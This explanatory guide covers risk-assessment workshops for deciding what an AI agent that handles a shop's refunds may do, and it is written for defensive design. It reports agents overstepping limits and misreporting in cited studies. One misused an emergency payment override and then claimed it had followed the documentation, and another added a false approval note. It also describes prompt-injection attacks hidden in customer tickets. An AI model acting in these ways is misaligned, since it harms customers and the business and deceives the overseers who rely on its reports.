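# Risk-assessment workshops for automating a business workflow with AI agents

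## What the workshop decides, who attends and what it produces

A risk-assessment workshop for an AI agent is a meeting in which the people who run, build and secure a business workflow decide how much of it to hand to the agent, and under what conditions. Risk workshops are far older than AI agents. Quail's *How to Plan and Run a Risk Management Workshop* draws on more than 250 of them, with between eight and 800 participants, and defines one as "a structured, large-group conversation about future uncertainties". The workshop has a set agenda and a facilitator, and it must produce specific results.

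For an AI agent, the results are decisions about one workflow, which means a repeated piece of business work with defined inputs, steps and results. The group decides:

- which actions the agent may take alone, which take effect only after a person agrees (approval-required actions), and which it must never cause (forbidden actions);
- how much harm a failure could still do once every enforced limit counts (the blast radius);
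- where a person checks a proposed action or finished work (human review);
- which records the agent and the systems around it produce (telemetry), and how soon anyone would notice a failure (detection time);
- how a limited trial on real work runs (a pilot), and which conditions, written beforehand, pause or end it (stop criteria);
- who accepts or refuses the risk that remains after all of this (residual risk).

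No single author or standard defines the method, so a company has to combine published material itself. Governments, cyber agencies and AI companies have published risk factors and lists of questions, and security teams have published agendas.

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads customers' tickets and the order records, issues refunds and emails customers. The shop receives 200 requests a working day, with an average refund of $60, so paying every request would cost it $12,000 a day. It wants at least 97% of requests handled correctly, meaning the right decision, amount and customer, and an accurate email. That target allows six mishandled requests a day, or thirty in a five-day week. The harm depends on the type of mistake. Overpaying a few customers by a few dollars each would cost the shop almost nothing, but a single email containing someone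 else's address is a privacy breach.

### Agents, fixed automation and employees

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose steps toward a goal and carries them out with tools. Definitions vary, as the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges. A tool connects the agent to another system, and an action is one thing the agent can do through a tool, such as reading a record or issuing a refund. The framework distinguishes the actions available to an agent from its autonomy, which is its freedom to choose among them. An agent that handles a shop's refunds has the same few actions whether it follows the refund policy line by line or uses its own judgement, but it is much harder to predict when it uses its own judgement.

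OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) compares three ways of processing an invoice. An employee checks it against the purchase order and escalates anything odd. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when the input falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses among its tools and adapts when information is missing. If invoice processing depends on a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse, the employee recognises that renewing it is a new commitment and asks someone, while the software stops. The agent may infer that renewal serves its task and try to pay. The payment may well go through even though nobody at the company agreed to a new contract, because the vendor and the amount can both be within the agent's limits.

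The refund agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose an angry customer correctly complains that a parcel came nine days late. The shop's policy is not to refund late deliveries, but the payment system accepts any refund up to the price of the order, and a refund would close the ticket. A working credential shows only that the agent can reach the payment system, so somebody at the shop has to decide beforehand which payments belong to its task.

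Part of the remedy is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. The refund agent has to read the order behind the current ticket, but it does not have to export the customer database or change prices. IMDA prefers using the surrounding software to block the agent from calling a tool over instructing the agent not to call it.

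One reason to distrust instructions is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the agent reads and the agent follows them against its user's wishes. The shop's policy and the customer's complaint both reach the language model as text, and OpenAI warns that retrieved documents may shape an agent's behaviour as directly as a user's instructions. A customer could add, under a complaint about a broken lamp, that a supervisor has already approved a refund of five times the price. The customer, who cannot issue refunds, is trying to use the agent's power to issue them. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy". *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* lists it among the privilege risks. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote this May 2026 guidance with five other cyber agencies, from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

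### Whether to use an agent at all

The screen comes before any design work because people who have already designed an agent rarely conclude that they don't need one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors suggest first looking at reducing or eliminating low-value processes, which may carry less risk than using an agent. The shop might find that many of its tickets come from customers asking about refunds for items they have returned. If scanning a return on arrival at the warehouse triggered the refund, customers would stop sending those tickets.

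For work that has to stay, Microsoft's *Business plan for AI agents* recommends ordinary code wherever the steps are clear, repeatable and strictly rule-bound, because it is faster, cheaper and more reliable. Questions about a fixed set of documents call for a search tool that summarises. An agent suits work that involves choices along the way, several systems in a changing order, or unclear requests. For example, a rule can handle a refund for an unopened item returned within thirty days, but not a request from a customer who says the colour differs from the photo and whose daughter has already worn the item. A design can also combine agents with fixed steps. A separate Microsoft adoption guide describes agents that talk to the user and then call a fixed flow to update the database.

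The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* advises departments to consider an agent only when the intended outcomes are clear, the decision boundaries are explicit, accountability is assigned, and the risks can be tested, monitored and managed over the system's life. A shop whose refund policy is unwritten and known only to two experienced employees does not meet the condition on decision boundaries, whatever software it buys.

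The rest is a judgement about risk, for which IMDA has the most usable list of factors. The right-hand column applies these factors to the refund agent.

| Factor | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| **Impact if something goes wrong** | |
| Tolerance of error | Low, since it moves money, though a typical mistake is about $60 |
| Sensitive data | Yes: names, addresses, purchases |
| Access to external systems | Yes: emails and refunds leave the company |
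| Read or write | Both |
| Reversibility | Poor: the shop cannot unsend an email and may not recover a refund |
| **Likelihood that something goes wrong** | |
| Autonomy | Depends on how closely it must follow the policy |
| Task complexity | Low for most tickets, high for disputes |
| Exposure to outside content | High: any customer can write a ticket |
| Outside supplier | Depends on whether the shop builds or buys |
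| System complexity | Low: one agent, few actions |

External systems add two risks, since data can leak out through them and hostile text can come in. IMDA sets no weights or threshold, so the group still has to reach an answer through discussion. The automation firm Dayos, one of the companies in the framework, turned a similar judgement into a procedure for its internal IT tickets. It scored every type of ticket on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the work. The agent handles about 60% of tickets alone and 30% with an engineer's approval, and it does not handle the remaining 10%. Dayos reports its savings in licence fees but no error rates, so there is little evidence of how well the sorting worked. Still, the case shows that the screen can give different answers for different requests within one workflow.

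The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this rules out the refund agent, which handles personal data and pays out money. By contrast, Clinton, deputy chief information security officer at the AI company Anthropic, warns in *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026) that a flat "no" drives employees to connect agents in secret, with no telemetry and generally no off switch. He wants a review to find the conditions under which the company would approve the agent. He gives no figures on secret adoption, and Anthropic sells agents, but the concern is plausible in any company where staff can sign up for software with a credit card.

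The shop in the example goes ahead because it considers its tickets too varied for rules to handle. It should at least record that it is departing from the agencies' advice, and why. It could also follow that advice more closely by having the agent prepare refunds for a person to issue.

### What the published question sets leave out

Once a workflow passes the screen, the group needs questions to ask about it. Three lists from 2026 are short enough to use in a meeting. Clinton asks what untrusted content the agent takes in, what actions it can take and on whose behalf, how much damage it could do if misaligned, and how well the company can observe it. OpenAI's seven-item checklist for security chiefs covers an inventory of agents, potential impact, a checkpoint before any expansion, authority limited to the task, realistic tests, reassessment after changes, and plans for intervention. The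 Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors sort risks into five classes: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

| Matter | Clinton: four questions | OpenAI: checklist | Australian Signals Directorate: risk classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for an agent | No | No | No (only in the introduction) |
| Hostile text from outsiders | Yes | Yes, as a test | Yes, under behaviour |
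| Limits on access and actions | Yes | Yes | Yes, under privilege |
| Size of the possible harm | Yes, scope times severity | Yes | No measure |
| Difficulty of undoing it | No | Yes | No (only in later advice) |
| Weak links between connected systems | No | In part | Yes, under design and structure |
| Tracing what happened | Yes | Yes | Yes, under accountability |
| Named owner | No | Yes | No (only in later advice) |
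| Whether the work meets its target | No | No | No |

Clinton's set of questions is the quickest to use, and the first, whether the agent reads anything an attacker could have written, is the most likely to change a design. If the answer is no, he puts the agent-specific risk near zero and advises moving quickly. His own case study suggests that this goes too far. Anthropic built an agent to help during security incidents. It had read-only access to logs, could post in a chat system and draft documents, and read no untrusted content. In November 2025 Anthropic moved it to a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, before the responsible human had arrived, the agent found the cause and asked another agent, which could write code, to produce a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it reached production, and Clinton reports no harm. But the agent did something its builders had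 not planned for, with no attacker involved. Clinton sensibly concludes that teams should limit an agent's access and actions rather than rely on what today's model seems unable to do.

OpenAI's guide covers effects better. Its questions cover which effects the agent can complete before another independent decision, and how hard those effects would be to reverse. The worst effect the agent can complete before that decision is the maximum completed effect. The checklist requires an accountable owner for each agent but has no item on who accepts the remaining risk.

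The five classes work better as prompts than as questions because each comes with an example scenario. In one, an organisation connects a third-party scheduling component to an agent that sorts support tickets, without properly reviewing the component's privileges. An attacker compromises the component and uses it to reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A group that looked only at the refund agent's own permissions would miss this route.

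Security specialists wrote all three sets, which explains the gap in the table's last row. A refund agent could pass every question and still turn down one in ten customers who are owed money. None of the sets has a separate question about whether some customers fare worse than others, for instance because they write poor English, although IMDA counts biased actions among the main risks of agents. The shop could reasonably start with Clinton's four questions, add OpenAI's on reversal and ownership, and use the agencies' stories if discussion stalls. It then has to add two questions of its own, about how often the agent will be wrong when nobody is attacking it and who loses out when it is. Microsoft advises recording current performance before building anything, and the shop needs that number for comparison. An agent that handles 97% of requests correctly would be an improvement if staff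 now manage 94%, but a decline if they manage 99%.

### A workable session

Several organisations have published workshop formats, but none quite fits an assessment of one workflow and one agent. *Performing threat modelling*, from the UK's Government Security Group, describes a series of workshops that cover, in order, what the team is working on, what could go wrong, how to respond and how to share the result. *Agile Threat Modelling*, from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, limits the session to 90 minutes, with ten minutes for drawing the system, thirty for imagining attacks, ten for voting and twenty for turning the top three threats into tasks. Both formats deal with security and were written before agents became a particular concern.

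The closest match is *How To Facilitate The Agentic AI Workshops*, a web guide with no named author. It prescribes four workshops of two and a half to three hours each, and includes an excellent "not an agent" log, which records each rejected idea with a better way to handle it. But it assumes that the company will build on a Microsoft platform, and ten hours or more is a lot for a business with one workflow. Microsoft's *Govern and Secure Agents* takes a day and covers governance across a whole organisation.

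There is little research on such meetings. One example, *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), studied a 90-minute workshop in one company in November 2025, at which three AI engineers, four developers and a product owner worked through 14 requirements linked to the EU's AI Act. It shows that a small group within a company can hold a session of this length, but the group did not include a security specialist, a lawyer or anyone whose daily work the system would change.

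The participants, materials and agenda that follow are therefore a synthesis.

Six people should attend, plus a facilitator with no stake in the outcome. The process owner knows what the workflow is for and is accountable for its results. A front-line worker knows what the tickets look like in practice. The engineer knows what the tools and credentials permit, which is often more than the design document suggests. Someone from security considers possible attackers, and someone from legal or privacy considers refund law and personal data. The sixth person has the authority to accept the residual risk. The Department for Education's *Performing threat modelling*, British guidance for software teams, likewise includes the senior responsible owner among the participants, along with developers and architects, and the Government of Canada wants privacy, security, legal and programme staff consulted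 early. In a small organisation one person may fill two roles, but the engineer who built the agent should not also accept its risk.

Companies most often leave out the front-line worker. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) found that workers' roles around AI systems often emerged only after deployment, which can leave people responsible for explaining or acting on outputs they have no authority to change. In the shop's refund workflow, the support employee who now decides refunds will probably review the agent's refunds. That employee should be present when someone proposes that a reviewer can check 200 refunds a day, and should give their view before the boss does.

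The group needs its material about a week ahead (the anonymous guide sets five business days). For the shop, that means a map of the refund process as people actually carry it out, the written policy, and the share of refund requests now handled correctly. The engineer brings a list of every system the agent would touch and what its credentials would let it do in each. Someone should also pull about fifty real tickets, including the worst ones, and remove personal details.

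Two 90-minute sessions work better than one long one because the engineer can use the days between them to check what the credentials actually permit.

1. The process owner states the purpose, the target and the current performance (10 minutes).
2. The front-line worker takes the group through real tickets on the process map (20 minutes).
3. The group applies the screen. If the answer is "not an agent", it records the better route and goes home (20 minutes).
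4. The group lists every action the agent could take and sorts the list (40 minutes).
5. In the second session, everyone looks for failures, including ordinary mistakes as well as attacks (35 minutes).
6. The group estimates how large each serious failure could grow and how long it could run unnoticed (20 minutes).
7. It settles human review, telemetry, the pilot and the stop criteria (20 minutes).
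8. The person with authority makes a decision, or names what is missing before one is possible (15 minutes).

Participants sort the agents' actions before looking for failures, because a failure can only do damage through an action. Thoughtworks tells facilitators to leave likelihood, impact and remedies until after the brainstorm, because discussing any of them uses up the time.

The written record can be short, and published templates cover parts of it. The Government Cyber Unit's *Secure by Design Example Threat Model*, built around a fictional British department, contains a system diagram, 14 threat events and a table that classifies them. Microsoft's *AI Agent Impact Assessment Template* has fields for the agent's version, its owner, the assessor and the date of the next review. The shop should also record the result of the screen with its reasons, the sorted action list, the blast-radius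 estimate, the plans for review, telemetry and the pilot, the stop criteria, and any objection that a participant wants on file. Each failure on the list needs a safeguard, a person responsible, a deadline and a form of proof. One entry might read: "Text in a ticket causes the agent to refund an order twice. Before the pilot, the engineer will set the payment system to reject a second full refund on the same order. A failed attempt in the test system will serve as proof."

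The record ends with the decision and the name of whoever made it. Maven's commercial course *Can We Trust This AI Agent?* has students choose among approve, pilot, conditionally approve, delay and reject, which is a better set of options than yes or no. Copies go to everyone who attended and, as the Government Security Group's guidance advises, to the people who monitor the live systems. The same guidance recommends asking security professionals who missed the workshops to review the result. Thoughtworks has teams check after 30 days whether they completed the actions they wrote down. The refund shop should do this check earlier, before the agent pays its first customer.

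## Allowed, approval-required and forbidden actions

In the longest step of the first session, the group lists every action the agent could take and marks each one as allowed, approval-required or forbidden. The company has to block the forbidden actions with something other than the agent's instructions.

### From tools to actions

The group needs a more detailed description of an agent than the list of tools engineers tend to give, because each tool offers many actions. The refund agent's tools are the ticket system, the order database, the payment system and email. OpenAI points out that even within one familiar product, searching tickets, changing records, sending messages outside the company and administering the service carry different risks.

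The group therefore follows a real ticket from arrival to closure and stops wherever the agent would access a system. At each stop, the engineer reads out everything the agent's account can do there, including actions nobody plans to use. It helps to check the same verbs every time: search, read, draft, send, create, edit, delete, export. For each action, the group writes down which data it involves, where the result goes, what changes, and whether the shop could undo it.

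Those four columns are a synthesis. OpenAI recommends recording the expected effect of each capability, together with its owner. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors want organisations to classify agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. For payments and email, the shop's entries might look like this:

| Action | Data touched | Destination | Effect | Can the shop undo it? |
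|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a payment | Amount, date, part of the card number | The agent | None | Nothing to undo, but the agent now holds the data |
| Refund to the original card | Order, amount | The customer's bank | Money leaves | Only if the customer pays it back |
| Refund to another account | Order, amount, new account number | Any bank | Money may reach a stranger | Rarely |
| Change stored bank details | Account number | Payment system | Later refunds go elsewhere | Yes, except for refunds already sent |
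| Draft an email | Name, order, free text | The shop's drafts folder | None yet | Yes |
| Send an email | Name, order, free text | Any address | Information leaves | No |

The verbs used to describe actions can be misleading. An agent that may edit an order record can also empty its fields, which destroys the information as thoroughly as deletion would. Turning down a customer is one of the refund agent's most important decisions, but the agent takes no payment action when it does so. It only sends an email and closes the ticket. A list built only from what the payment system can do would leave out every wrongly refused refund, so "decline a request" needs its own line.

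### Sorting the list

No published source gives a full procedure for sorting actions into allowed, approval-required and forbidden, so the four questions below combine guidance from different sources. The group asks them in order about each action and stops at the first one that determines its category.

1. Would it be unacceptable for this to happen even once, or would it weaken a safeguard or destroy a record? Then the action is forbidden.
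2. Does the task need the action? If not, the engineer takes it away from the agent, and it goes on no list.
3. Could a mistake do serious damage that the shop cannot easily reverse, for example by paying out a large sum, disclosing private data or committing the shop to a contract? Then the action requires approval.
4. If none of this applies, the agent may act alone, within limits that the group writes down.

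Published guidance partly supports sorting actions into allowed, approval-required and forbidden. OpenAI advises companies to mark production changes, movements of sensitive data and significant external or financial actions as boundaries, each with an enforced limit, a required approval and a way to recover. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs approval. They would also bar agents from changing their own privileges.

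As an example of the danger to records, the agencies describe an agent that installs software patches and can write to the whole file system. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The shop can go further and forbid deletion, since no refund requires it.

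The agent refuses both unlisted and forbidden actions, but forbidden actions also require the engineer to block other routes to the same effect. Because changing bank details is forbidden, the engineer has to look for every way the agent could change them and block each one. Changing a product photo is unlisted only because the refund agent has no use for it, and the group could add it later without much debate.

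Many entries also need a condition, because the same action can belong on different lists depending on its values. For example, the payment system uses the same command to refund $80 to the original card, $300 to that card, or $80 to an unknown account.

Refusal has to be the default for unlisted actions because nobody can foresee all of them and because tools change. OpenAI warns that a connector (the software that links an agent to a service) that can only read data today may gain the ability to change it in an update. If unlisted actions were allowed by default, that update would let the agent change data without anyone having decided to allow it.

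*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), an independent report that proposes a framework for evaluating company agents, suggests that, short of refusing an action, software could hold it, narrow it or pass it to a person before it takes effect. In one of the report's examples, a finance agent may prepare a $75,000 payment, but the instruction must not go out until the required approval exists. If the refund agent requested a customer's entire order history, the software could narrow the request by returning only the order that the ticket concerns.

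Under the default, an employee has to finish every ticket the agent gets stuck on, and staff who meet too many pointless refusals will press for broad access or find a way around the system. OpenAI advises that operators should always know which boundary blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception.

### When every part is permitted

Even a careful list of actions can miss important consequences. When OpenAI's invoice agent tries to renew a lapsing subscription, no single component has a basis for blocking the payment, yet the renewal is a legally binding contract. OpenAI addresses this by tying the agent's authority to its task and requiring independent approval for any new commitment.

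That means writing an action's purpose into its entry on the list. The entry "Pay a vendor up to the limit" would allow the renewal. Narrowing it to "Pay an invoice that matches an existing purchase order" would exclude the renewal, so the default refusal would stop it.

The shop can treat refunds the same way by requiring a reason from a short list (returned, damaged or wrong item) that excludes late delivery. The agent could still choose a false reason, so wherever possible the payment system should check it against a fact the agent cannot alter, such as the warehouse's scan of the returned parcel. For a damaged item, the only evidence may be the customer's word and a photo. The shop then has to rely on the agent's judgement, and the only firm protection is the limit on the refund amount.

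Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. For example, an agent can disclose a customer's address to a stranger only if it can both read private data and send messages. OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. If a person approves each reply, the agent can't send one unchecked, but it has still read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them by some other permitted path. At the shop, this could be a ticket comment that customers can view when they log in. Another dangerous pair in OpenAI's guide is a command shell, which lets an agent run arbitrary commands, and unrestricted network access.

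Checking every pair of actions takes too long in a meeting, since even twelve actions make 66 pairs. It is faster to mark the actions that read private data and the actions that could let information leave the company, then discuss only the combinations of the two. The group should count requests to other agents as a way for information to leave, since Clinton's incident-response agent got code written just by asking another agent.

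Once the group has found a harmful pair, it can often restrict one of the two instead of giving up either. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Australia's industry department commissioned from the Gradient Institute, describes having the agent work only with placeholders. Separate software checks whether the recipient may have each piece of data and then fills in the real values. The refund agent could write "Dear CUSTOMER_NAME" without handling the name. If the software also takes the email address from the order, the agent cannot choose a different recipient.

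### Enforcement, layer by layer

Listing an action as forbidden does not prevent an agent from taking it. OpenAI's general rule is to place each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, and to use several controls because no single one can establish that an action is safe. Suppose a customer's ticket about a broken lamp contains hidden text telling the agent to pay the refund into a new bank account and to email the names and addresses of the last ten people who bought the same lamp.

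The first layer is the shop's instructions to the agent. The shop can tell the agent to treat tickets as information and never as orders, and a good model will usually comply. Instructions are also the only layer that can guide the agent's judgement, for example on whether a photo shows real damage. But prompt injection can override them, and OpenAI calls instructions alone a weak defence. They may fail even without an attacker, when the agent can only finish its task by breaking a rule.

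The next layer is the tool boundary, where software checks each action the agent requests before a tool carries it out. The simplest measure is to remove an action. Clinton advises companies that fear losing their production database to take the "delete" verb out of the agent's tools. Similarly, a refund agent with no tool for searching other customers' orders cannot look up who else bought the lamp. The software can also check values, such as whether the recipient's account matches the original payment. It cannot stop actions that bypass the tool boundary, and Clinton notes that an agent controlling an engineer's browser or command line could delete a production resource that way.

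Such checks also depend on the facts available to them. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) studied actions that were valid and had the user's approval but still broke company policy, because the agent couldn't see the deciding facts. They built cases in eight categories and reviewed all 600 runs from five leading models by hand. The refund agent could easily face such a case if a customer asks the shop for a refund and also asks the card company to reverse the charge. If only the finance team's system records the reversal, the agent will refund the customer a second time, and a check that reads only the order won't stop it. For each refund rule, the group should therefore note the deciding fact and the system that holds it.

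Limits in the affected system block actions that get past the tool boundary. If the payment system can pay only the original account, the first demand in the ticket fails whichever route the agent takes. Limits on amounts and recipients are strongest here. However, the payment system has no information about a refund's purpose, so a refund for a late parcel goes through like any other if the amount is small enough.

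A credential is the key or token that software presents to prove that it may use a system, and a short-lived one limits how long access lasts. The shop could issue one per ticket that opens only that order and expires within minutes. The agent could then not read other customers' orders, and a thief would gain little from stealing the credential. However, the credential can still be misused while it is valid, and a change to the agent's authority may not take effect in time. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buying agent authorized to spend $20,000. During several days of negotiation, its owner notices a mistake and cuts the limit to $10,000, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes the deal above the new limit. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that attackers can exploit outdated permissions of this kind, and they recommend checking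 authority again at every request.

Isolated execution means running the agent in a closed, temporary environment (a sandbox), away from the company's other files and keys. Clinton's principle is that this environment should never hold a credential worth stealing. In Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent product for office work, a separate server adds the real credentials to remote sessions' requests after they leave the sandbox. Isolation matters most for agents that write and run code. It does not prevent harm the agent does through its permitted tools, and the refund agent could meet both demands in the ticket with those tools.

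The last layer lets the agent's environment connect only to network destinations on a list. Clinton considers this the strongest control against prompt injection because a hijacked agent then has nowhere to send what it has read. That is true only if no destination on the list passes data on to strangers. The refund agent has to email customers, and the malicious ticket came from a customer. The restriction would stop the agent from uploading the ten buyers' addresses to an unknown website, but the agent could still email them to that customer.

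### How often agents break rules they have read

The case for all these layers would be weaker if agents reliably followed written rules. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues at NAVER AI Lab, 2026) tested whether they do. The team built seven fictional organisations with staff, internal documents, chat and work tools. They wrote 97 scenarios in which an agent could complete its task only by breaking a rule, for example by making a payment that lacked a required signature. In one version of each scenario, the rule was in an internal document that the task pointed to. In another, the user stated the same rule in the request. The tests covered twelve open models, whose weights anyone can download, over 13,968 runs in total.

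The agents broke the rule in 32.2% of runs on average when it was in a document and in 4.7% when the user stated it. These rates rose to 43.6% and 8.5% when Lee and colleagues added pressure to finish, by instructing the agent to see the task through and sending up to six automatic reminders whenever it stopped early. Agents rarely missed the rule. In 98.3% of the document violations under pressure, it had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. The researchers also had another language model examine a sample of runs. In 87 of the 98 document violations in that sample, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before acting.

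One agent had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures but had only one. The payment tool had an exception option for re-sending payments that a bank had returned. The agent stopped twice and reported the missing signature. After the second reminder, it noted what the option was for, used it anyway, and reported that it had followed the documentation. Agents used exception options in 52 of the 178 violations that the second model examined, more than any other route. The engineer should therefore list every emergency override as a separate action, and the group will usually want to forbid it.

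Another agent needed a finance chief's signature on a regulatory return. It added a false note that the chief had approved by email, then submitted the return. An approval protects the shop only if it is recorded somewhere the agent cannot write to, so a ticket comment reading "approved by Dana" must not be enough to release a large refund.

These percentages don't measure how often agents break rules in ordinary work, because every scenario forced a choice between the task and the rule, the approvers were away, and the agent had no way to ask anyone for help. The models also differed widely. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the document rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%. Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models and only one harness, the software that connects a model to its tools.

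Still, refund work often sets the customer's wishes against the shop's policy, because a refund is the quickest way to satisfy an angry customer. If ten tickets a day involved this conflict, a violation rate of 8.5% would mean almost one improper refund a day, and a rate of 43.6% would mean more than four. The shop can at least put its main rules directly into the agent's task, where agents follow them more often than in a handbook. It should also give the agent an easy way to pass a ticket to a person, which the agents in the experiment lacked.

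### What checks outside the model achieve

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tried the alternative on a simulated airline help desk. The airline's booking tools accept any well-formed request, so an agent can cancel a booking against policy without getting an error. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small, old model. In 78% of its failures, the final database was wrong and no tool had reported a problem.

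The researchers then added four fixed checks, which read the database before each change and rejected requests that broke particular rules. One check blocked any attempt to change the number of passengers. Over 50 tasks with five attempts each, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 15 fresh attempts per task found nearly the same gain. With the newer GPT-5.2, the rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers did not repeat that test.

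Almost the whole gain came from the check on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it intervened. Another check was right only 5% of the times it intervened, so it mostly blocked requests it should have let through. More than half of the small model's attempts still failed with the checks in place, because preventing a wrong cancellation does not make an agent find the right solution. Reddy and colleagues' software let a request through if a check crashed, which avoids spoiling an experiment. The shop should not copy this, because a payment system should refuse a request when a check crashes.

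Writing such checks takes work because policies are long. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model draft them from the written policy, then used ordinary software to look for defects. The software repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for an airline and 13% of those for a retailer. For example, one clause required the agent to authenticate the customer before any action. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookups needed to authenticate the customer, so the agent could never have authenticated anyone.

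With the remaining rules in force, the share of data-changing requests that violated the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. The airline's starting figure is 36.8% on a looser reading of the customer-confirmation rule, which is still high for an agent with the policy in its instructions. The agent ran on a mid-sized open model and completed at least as many tasks as before.

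Yu and colleagues counted retail requests that broke a policy clause, while Reddy and colleagues counted completed tasks, so their results can differ without conflicting. Reddy and colleagues found that checks added little in a retail setting because the tools there already rejected many forbidden changes. A check can prevent many violations without increasing the number of completed tasks, so a company that judges its checks only by the agent's success rate may conclude that they are useless.

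The most relevant test for a refund agent involved bank payments and hidden instructions from an attacker. The main rule let the agent pay only accounts that the user had named or that appeared in past transactions. Without protection, 46.5% of attacks succeeded. With the rules, the attacker's account received nothing in 288 runs, although in eight of them the agent sent money to a known payee instead, which the policy allowed. The main rule also blocked a genuine bill, because the account number appeared only in the bill. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, but the test had only 16 of these tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The shop's problem is easier, because it can send a refund back to the original source of the payment.

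### Agents whose actions nobody can list

This assumes that the group can list the agent's actions, which Reid and colleagues argue is impossible for many agents. Conventional risk assessment requires someone to list a system's activities before it is approved, but a general-purpose agent, such as a "digital worker" that takes on whatever a department needs, has no fixed set of activities. They report that many such agents never get past the experimental stage because assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot describe. Organisations usually respond by narrowing the agent until it fits the assessment, which leaves mostly procedural tasks. The reasoning is sound, though Reid and colleagues give no figures for how many agents remain experimental for this reason.

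The objection has little force against the refund agent. Reid and colleagues themselves say that a tightly limited scope works well for some agents, including customer-service agents that handle refund disputes. The objection is also weaker than it first appears for agents that do varied work with ordinary business tools. An engineer can't list every task an office assistant might receive, but can list the actions that its calendar, mailbox and document store allow. Such a list stops being useful once the agent has a web browser or a command line, because the entries "visit any page" and "run any command" cover almost everything.

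As one alternative, Reid and colleagues suggest having a person approve the agent's plan for a particular task before the agent proceeds. They report no trial of this, but Barrak's experiment, which they cite, gives some reason to think it would catch real problems. In that experiment, three agents planned, carried out and criticised work. A flawed plan at the start was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected few of the errors.

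An approved plan may not cover every decision an agent faces. Suppose a manager approves an office agent's plan for a trade fair stand, which is to book a hotel, order leaflets and write to twenty exhibitors. Then the hotel asks for a non-refundable deposit, and the printer will only deliver to customers who sign an annual contract. The plan mentions neither, so the agent is in the same position as the invoice agent with its lapsing subscription. The agent may also read a web page with hidden instructions after the manager has approved the plan. The agents that Lee and colleagues tested wrote down rules and then broke them, so there is little reason to expect agents to follow a plan more reliably.

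Plan approval becomes much safer if software turns the approved plan into temporary permissions. For example, until Friday the agent may email twenty named exhibitors, spend up to $900 at a named hotel and order from a named printer. Anything else needs the manager's approval. Reid and colleagues describe a related technique in which the planning agent writes a script, and an interpreter runs it, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks transfers to unauthorised destinations.

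When a manager approves plans, somebody still has to list the actions, but only for one task at a time. The company still needs its permanent list of forbidden actions, since a busy manager might approve a plan that includes one. Approving plans is a reasonable option for a general agent whose tasks are large enough to justify a manager's attention. For 200 refunds a day, a manager would have to approve 200 plans, and the shop would save very little work.

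A company can also replace one general agent with several narrow ones, each with a short list of allowed actions. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated such a company, with 11 agents in six departments. Each agent could see only the tools for its role, and the servers rejected any request without a valid identity token. Many of the models they tested could do the work within a single role, but success dropped markedly on tasks that required several handovers.

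### The refund agent's permissions

For the refund agent, the group might agree on this table:

| Action | List | Condition | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket and its order | Allowed | Only the order behind the current ticket | Credential that opens one order and then expires |
| Add an internal note | Allowed | No changes to existing text | Ticket system |
| Refund up to $100 | Allowed | Total per order, to the original payment method | Payment system |
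| Refund more than $100 | Approval required | A person agrees to the exact order and amount | Payment system, which releases it only from a staff account |
| Send a standard email | Allowed | Software takes the address and details from the order | Email tool without a field for address or free text |
| Send a free-text email | Approval required | A person reads and sends the draft | Email system, which lets the agent save drafts only |
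| Decline a request | Allowed | The standard email offers a review by an employee | Ticket system, which closes a declined ticket only after that email |
| Refund to a different account | Forbidden | None | Payment system |
| Change bank details | Forbidden | None | No such tool, and no such right for the agent's account |
| Delete or overwrite records, including logs | Forbidden | None | No such tool, and no such right for the agent's account |
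| Use an emergency override | Forbidden | None | Payment system |
| Anything else | Refused | The ticket goes to an employee | Check at the tool boundary |

The $100 limit is a business judgement. It has to apply to the total refunded on each order, because otherwise the agent could refund a $180 order in two payments of $90 without approval. The limit does not cap the agent's total refunds across orders in a day, so the group has to consider that total when it estimates the blast radius.

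Allowing the agent to decline requests is the most debatable entry. If the agent wrongly declines a request, the shop can still pay later if the customer objects, but many customers will not object even when the shop owes them money. A cautious shop could require approval for refusals at first and drop the requirement once it has checked a few hundred of them.

Some legitimate requests will require forbidden actions. For example, a customer may have closed the card they paid with, or may exercise a legal right to have their data deleted. Employees handle both cases under their own accounts. The group should avoid creating an exception for the agent, since an attacker would claim to be such a customer.

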